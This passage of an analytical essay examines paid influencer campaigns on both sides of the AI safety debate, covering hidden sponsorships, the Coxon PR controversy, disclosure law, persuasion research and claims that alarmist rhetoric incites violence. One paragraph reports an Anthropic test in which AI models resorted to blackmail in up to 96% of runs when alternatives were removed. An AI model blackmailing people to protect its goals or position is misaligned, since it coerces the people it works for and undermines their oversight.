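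A site known for doubting mainstream climate science covered Hossenfelder's video the day after it came out, in Worrall (2026), *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us*. Hossenfelder's title is accurate, but it also works very well as clickbait. People who see only the title learn that somebody pays for warnings about AI, but not who pays or that she refused. This will also hurt safety groups that have never written a creator's script.

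### Following the money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology and writes a newsletter called AI Panic, had been telling a broader version of this story for years. Her blog lists "Panic-as-a-Business is Expanding" and an article about effective altruists spending half a billion dollars on an "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem. In *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*, an interview on the AI Inside podcast, she argued that some safety organizations spread fear through questionable surveys and media influence.

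David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, drew on her research when he blamed public dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". By November 2025 the figure had grown to $1 billion, the amount given for the alleged plot in the headline of Roytburg (2025), *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

The spending is real, but the half-billion-dollar total includes technical research, salaries and fellowships as well as persuasion. AI in Context's first two videos together cost about $334,000, less than 0.1% of that total. Working out how much is spent on frightening the public would require separating those budgets.

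The critics' claims about motive need more evidence than their claims about spending. A blogger at fromjason.xyz complains that Hank Green promoted Yudkowsky's book in an hour-long video and then made another that sounded like the talking points of AI company bosses. The blogger sees "an obvious regulatory-capture strategy", meaning that big companies are seeking rules that smaller rivals and open-source developers can't meet. The evidence is that Green's arguments resemble Sam Altman's. But two people can favour the same policy for different reasons, and Green leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone is silly.

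Some donors do have a financial interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic. Political groups backed by rival companies say that the rules safety advocates want would favour Anthropic.

Whether that interest should worry a viewer depends on what a video asks for. An investor in Anthropic could profit from a licensing law that only the richest companies could afford to obey, but would probably lose a lot if governments stopped everyone from building more powerful AI, which is what MIRI wants. So the theory that donors are protecting an investment fits some campaigns much better than others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and one of the people behind AI 2027, told the newspaper that advocates aren't raising the alarm to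 help AI companies. But he thinks many of them may be too cosy with those companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

On the right, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses effective altruists of building a fake grassroots movement to win over conservatives through a group called Humans First. It objects that conservatives would have no meaningful representation among the people who write and enforce the resulting safety standards. That complaint is reasonable, and safety groups could meet it by giving conservatives a real say. The word "fake" is harder to justify, because supporters can be sincere even when donors pay for the organizers and adverts, and most Americans already tell pollsters that they favour government rules for AI.

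Weiss-Blatt has also attacked the message directly. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she complains that a documentary about AI risk treats Yudkowsky as the equal of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and she introduces him as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. He did write it, but he has also worked on AI risk for more than twenty years, and describing him this way doesn't discredit the same worry when it comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize.

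Some criticism is valid regardless of the funders' motives. Huxiu discusses an Anthropic test in which models resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately removed every acceptable alternative, and by Huxiu's account the rate under normal conditions was zero. Headlines and short videos reported the 96% figure without these conditions, an omission viewers can check against Anthropic's report.

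Huxiu also makes mistakes when it discusses motive. It traces paid ordinary-looking messengers to the public relations pioneer Edward Bernays, and credits him with the "Four Minute Men" in the 1920s. The Four Minute Men were in fact a US government programme during the First World War, in which 75,000 volunteers gave short speeches from official material.

### The resignation and the public relations firm

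Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows how a denial of outside help can do more damage than the help itself. On 9 September, the day after his post, Fox News host Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties on his whistleblowing and coming out. Coxon replied, "Not at all."

About two weeks later, the technology and politics publication Pirate Wires reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with him. It cited two people familiar with the matter and a 9 September email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) treated this as proof that he had misled the public. DEY. represents Yudkowsky and has advised MIRI.

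The email is from the day after Coxon's post, so it doesn't contradict what he told The Washington Post, that he hadn't worked with any organization to promote the announcement before he published it. He acknowledged asking about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. RedState fairly points out that Baier's question wasn't limited to the time before the post. If the firm was already arranging Coxon's interviews when he spoke to Baier, "not at all" was wrong. Nobody has published the exact times needed to tell whether it was, and whether Coxon knew. RedState also says the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance to coincide with Coxon's publicity, which would suggest that somebody knew the publicity was coming. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

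Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out that the investigation doesn't challenge Coxon's claims about AI. It also lists Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher and well-known critic of talk about extinction, among the firm's clients. The firm has advised Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI too, which Fei-Fei Li co-founded, so its client list is poor evidence of a plot by one camp.

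Coxon's finances aren't evidence of a plot either. He left Anthropic before his shares vested and still owns shares in OpenAI, which he also attacked in his thread. If governments acted on his warning, those shares would probably lose value.

Hiring someone to handle media calls is normal for a person whose post has reached tens of millions of people. If Coxon had told Baier that a firm was helping with interviews, few viewers would have cared. His denial gave hostile writers a story about honesty, which is easier to follow than an argument about superintelligence. Communicators who use any paid help should expect to be asked about it and agree on a true answer beforehand.

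### How the industry pays influencers

Companies and investors who want fewer restrictions on AI also pay creators, and some of their campaigns have been much less open. In May 2026 WIRED's Taylor Lorenz reported on Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, and its backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

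In the first of the campaign's two stages, lifestyle influencers posted cheerful material about American innovation. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian account of WIRED's findings, describes an Instagram post by Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million followers. When WIRED saw the post, it was labelled as an advert but didn't name the advertiser. The Insider later found that it had been edited to mention a partnership with Build American AI.

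In the second stage, marketing agencies offered creators $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. One suggested script had the speaker worry that China could get her children's personal data, then say she was on Team USA. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the agencies encouraged influencers to deliver such lines while cooking or looking after children. Some influencers refused because they disliked the focus on China or didn't want to turn family videos into political messages.

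WIRED's evidence is stronger than the evidence for Hossenfelder's anonymous sponsor because its sources included an employee of one of the agencies and several creators who had received the offer. It is less clear what the companies themselves contributed. OpenAI said it had no corporate ties to Build American AI or Leading the Future and had given them no money or other support, which can be true even though its president is a major backer.

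At Trazzi's price for TikTok adverts, $5,000 would buy between 330,000 and 1 million views. It is more than 12 times the highest fee in Singh's proposed affiliate programme. An organization paying that much presumably values having a mother who seems to be sharing her own worries in her kitchen, which an advert can't provide.

A larger investigation followed on 16 November 2026. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that over 80 influencers on X have likely taken money to promote articles that mostly favour the AI industry. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, an AI safety watchdog, so it has a side in this dispute. The investigator, Philip Dowdell, published his data, so others can check his work.

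Dowdell began with shortened links that passed through an address called mycreator.studio before reaching an article. Many of the final addresses contained a tag naming Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. He found more than 8,000 posts with such links, most of them unrelated to AI, and at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Some attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and others defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China. Most of the posts did not mention payment.

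The links are good evidence that Urban Legend organized the campaigns. An archived agreement from 2023 supports the claim about payment, because it promises creators a fee for each click, sign-up or other action the company tracks. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links also publicly invited others to sign up as paid influencers. Dowdell writes "likely" because it is still an inference that each of the 80 was paid for each AI post. The evidence about who the client was is the weakest. One post named Build American AI as the advertiser, and others promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group connected to Sacks, but nobody has shown that Nvidia paid for anything.

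Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (2026) is less careful. It omits the word "likely" from its headline and opens by stating that a couple of industry groups paid all the influencers, which Dowdell didn't establish. It later acknowledges that there is no conclusive link to Nvidia. It also reports that Urban Legend's links began running through a new address the day after the Midas Project contacted the company, which looks like an attempt to make future campaigns harder to trace.

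Three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI, so someone may have paid to spread safety messages through the same hidden route. Dowdell deserves credit for including this detail, which is awkward for his own side. Any safety group that has used Urban Legend should disclose it before someone else does.

### Whether rivals' conduct is an excuse

A campaigner might conclude that safety groups shouldn't label their paid posts if their opponents don't, because if hidden payments work, the side with less money seems to need them more. According to Huxiu, Build American AI has over $140 million in political money behind it, more than 17 times the most that the Future of Life Institute said it might spend on Protect What's Human.

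But the richer side can afford more hidden payments too. Safety groups that compete this way are outspent, and they also give up their credibility, one of the few advantages that money can't buy. They have asked the public to distrust companies that conceal things, so a safety group caught concealing its own payments would look worse than a marketing firm, because people expect less of marketing firms.

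Opponents can also use an exposed campaign as evidence for their own claims. The campaign WIRED reported on was meant to make Americans wary of China. A month after the report, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) used it to argue that the United States hypes a "China AI threat". The campaign had given Chinese state media an example of American propaganda documented by an American reporter.

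Every exposed campaign also makes honest ones less believable. A viewer who has read about the $5,000 videos may assume that the next creator to mention AI has taken money, whichever side the creator is on. The industry's conduct therefore gives safety groups a reason to disclose more. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into the opposing camps has polarized the field. She thinks policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or resist, while harms to civil rights get too little attention.

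People are also poor judges of methods that favour their own conclusions. A LessWrong commenter on *The $100B plan with 70% risk of killing us all* objected that the video made misleading claims and used footage meant to frighten viewers. The commenter thought LessWrong would have criticized an equally misleading video with the opposite conclusion, whereas this one had received only positive comments. Safety groups can guard against this bias by asking someone who doubts the extinction argument to review a video before release, and by imagining how they would judge the same script and payment terms if Build American AI used them.

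Safety groups can still pay creators, but they should stop concealing the sponsorship. A labelled sponsorship with an honest script uses the same channel as the industry's campaigns and keeps most of the reach.

### What the law requires

Disclosure law is weaker for political messages than many creators assume. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects creators and advertisers to disclose a "material connection", such as a payment, clearly and conspicuously. But the commission's authority comes from a law against deceptive practices in commerce, and a warning about superintelligence isn't a product. Federal election law requires disclaimers mainly on paid messages about candidates. A sponsored video about AI risk that names no candidate and sells nothing may therefore not be covered by either set of rules.

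Britain has a similar gap. Its advertising code requires adverts to be obviously identifiable, and the regulator generally treats an influencer's post as an advert if someone paid for it and had some control over what it said. A post that follows a funder's finished script would probably count, but one funded by a grant that leaves the creator free to choose what to say may not. Consumer law is stricter. Creators who promote a product must disclose any reward, even if the company had no say in the wording. Since 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. But this law is again about selling things to consumers.

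Platforms can be stricter than governments. FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter’s feed* notes that TikTok bans paid political advertising, including political content that creators are paid to make. If TikTok counts a call for or against AI regulation as political, the $5,000 videos break its rules even with a label, and so would a clip in which a safety group pays a teacher to support a bill. A safety group planning such a clip should ask TikTok first or use another platform.

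A creator who meets every legal disclosure requirement may still hide what viewers most want to know. In the original post, Strahle disclosed that it was an advert, but not that a political group linked to AI investors had paid for it.

### What disclosure does to persuasion

Funders who hide their payments presumably believe a label would make the message less persuasive, and experiments with commercial advertising suggest they are partly right. In 2016 Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed people an online advert written to look like a news article, and fewer than one in ten recognized it as advertising. Labels in the middle or at the bottom of the page worked better than labels at the top, and the words "advertising" and "sponsored" worked better than vaguer ones. People who recognized the advert tended to judge it more harshly. Martin Eisend and colleagues pooled many such experiments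 in 2020 and also found that disclosure made people more aware that they were being persuaded and somewhat less favourable to the brand and the source.

The low rate of recognition matters as much as the harsher judgments. If most people don't notice a label, it barely reduces the message's persuasiveness, but it also informs few viewers. A creator's spoken disclosure of who paid is harder to miss than a line of small text, so it should inform more viewers and reduce persuasion more.

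Naming the sponsor may damage credibility less for AI warnings than for shampoo adverts, because viewers know that a shampoo company wants their money, while a group that campaigns on AI risk can plausibly say that it believes its own message. It could also do more damage if viewers have heard that AI risk is a billionaires' plot. Researchers could test this cheaply, by the standards of these campaigns, by showing the same video with no disclosure, a "sponsored" label, or a spoken sentence naming the funder and explaining who controlled the script.

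A rough calculation shows when hiding payments would help a funder. Suppose the funder sponsors 30 videos, and disclosure would make each one 10% less persuasive. Hiding the payments then gains the equivalent of three videos. But if each hidden payment has a 2% chance of being exposed, there is a 45% chance that at least one will be. On average, hiding the payments does more harm than good if exposure would wipe out more than about 22% of the 30 videos' combined effect.

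The 2% is an invented figure, and using it this way assumes that the secrets come out independently, which they might not. Urban Legend's campaigns shared a tracking address, so one investigator could uncover two dozen of them at once. A funder that uses one brief, one agency and one payment system has the same weakness.

### The charge of inciting violence

Some critics think alarming messages could lead to violence as well as lost trust. An anonymous man who claims to direct a secret AI laboratory paid Yudkowsky $10,000 to debate him in public. In *Watch the Eliezer Yudkowsky vs. Secret AI Lab Director Debate*, Shapira summarizes the man's warning that saying "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" could incite unstable people to harm AI researchers and their families. Yudkowsky replied that the chance of extinction is too high to stay silent.

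The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that after the April 2026 Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home, industry insiders, including OpenAI's chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, publicly blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the name of the alleged attacker had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

That links the suspect to the message, and together with his reported messages in PauseAI's chat server, it gives the charge some basis. It doesn't show that the message caused the attack. Nearly all of the many people who have read the book or heard its title have hurt nobody, and someone already drawn to violence may look for a cause that seems to justify it. Lehane isn't a neutral judge either, since his employer would benefit if people stopped warning about its products. But even a rare effect would matter. If a message reached 100 million people and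 moved one in 50 million of them to violence, there would be two attacks, and no survey would detect an effect that small.

Yudkowsky's reply answers only part of the objection. If the danger is as grave as he believes, people should hear about it, just as they should hear about a poisoned water supply even if someone might attack the polluter. That justifies the warning, but communicators still have to choose which words to use, whom to blame and what to ask people to do.

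His 2023 article in *Time* shows how much can go wrong at that stage. He argued that governments should enforce an international ban on large AI training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A 20-second clip could easily include the airstrike but leave out that he was describing how states should uphold an agreement, not inviting readers to attack anybody.

The riskiest message would combine a prediction of certain death, a few named culprits and no lawful way to stop them. Each part attracts attention, and someone who believed all three might think violence was proportionate. Communicators can avoid this combination without softening their estimate of the danger. They can criticize companies and laws instead of calling individuals murderers. They can also give people something lawful to do, which tends to make frightening messages more persuasive as well.

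Communicators can also explain why, by their own reasoning, violence would fail. Burning down one executive's house wouldn't stop a single training run, because his company and its rivals would carry on. A worldwide halt needs governments, and politicians are less likely to cooperate with a movement that people associate with firebombs. This argument should be part of the ordinary message. PauseAI was right to condemn the attack, but a condemnation afterwards comes too late to dissuade the attacker.

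### Whether trust has fallen

All of this could have damaged public trust in people who warn about AI, but there is no good data on whether it has. Nobody seems to have published a poll tracking trust in AI safety groups over time. Most of the evidence is anecdotal: articles by critics, hostile comments under videos, and acquaintances who dismissed a channel as hype. Many of the critics were already hostile before any of the payments became public, so their criticism isn't evidence that anyone lost trust.

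Polls about AI itself are a poor substitute for polls about trust in the people warning of its dangers. In David Shor's polling after Coxon's resignation, most voters took the threat to humanity's survival seriously, so a general collapse in the warning's credibility by then is unlikely. But people can accept a warning while distrusting those who spread it, and the polling came before Pirate Wires published its story about the public relations firm later in September.

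Polling people about the groups by name would also be difficult, because most have probably never heard of them. If 5% of 1,500 respondents recognized ControlAI, only 75 could meaningfully say whether they trusted it. The margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, so the poll could detect only a large fall in trust.

Creators' own viewers are easier to study. A funder could survey a channel's regular viewers before a sponsored video and a month after it, asking whether they trust the creator to be honest about AI, and run the same survey on a similar channel without a sponsor. It could also show volunteers a sponsored video, telling half of them about the payment at the start and the other half only at the end. If those who find out at the end trust the creator less, the gap is an estimate of how much trust creators lose when a hidden payment is discovered. The researchers should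 then ask both groups how much they trust a different creator who covers AI and has taken no money, because the discovery may reduce trust in that creator too.
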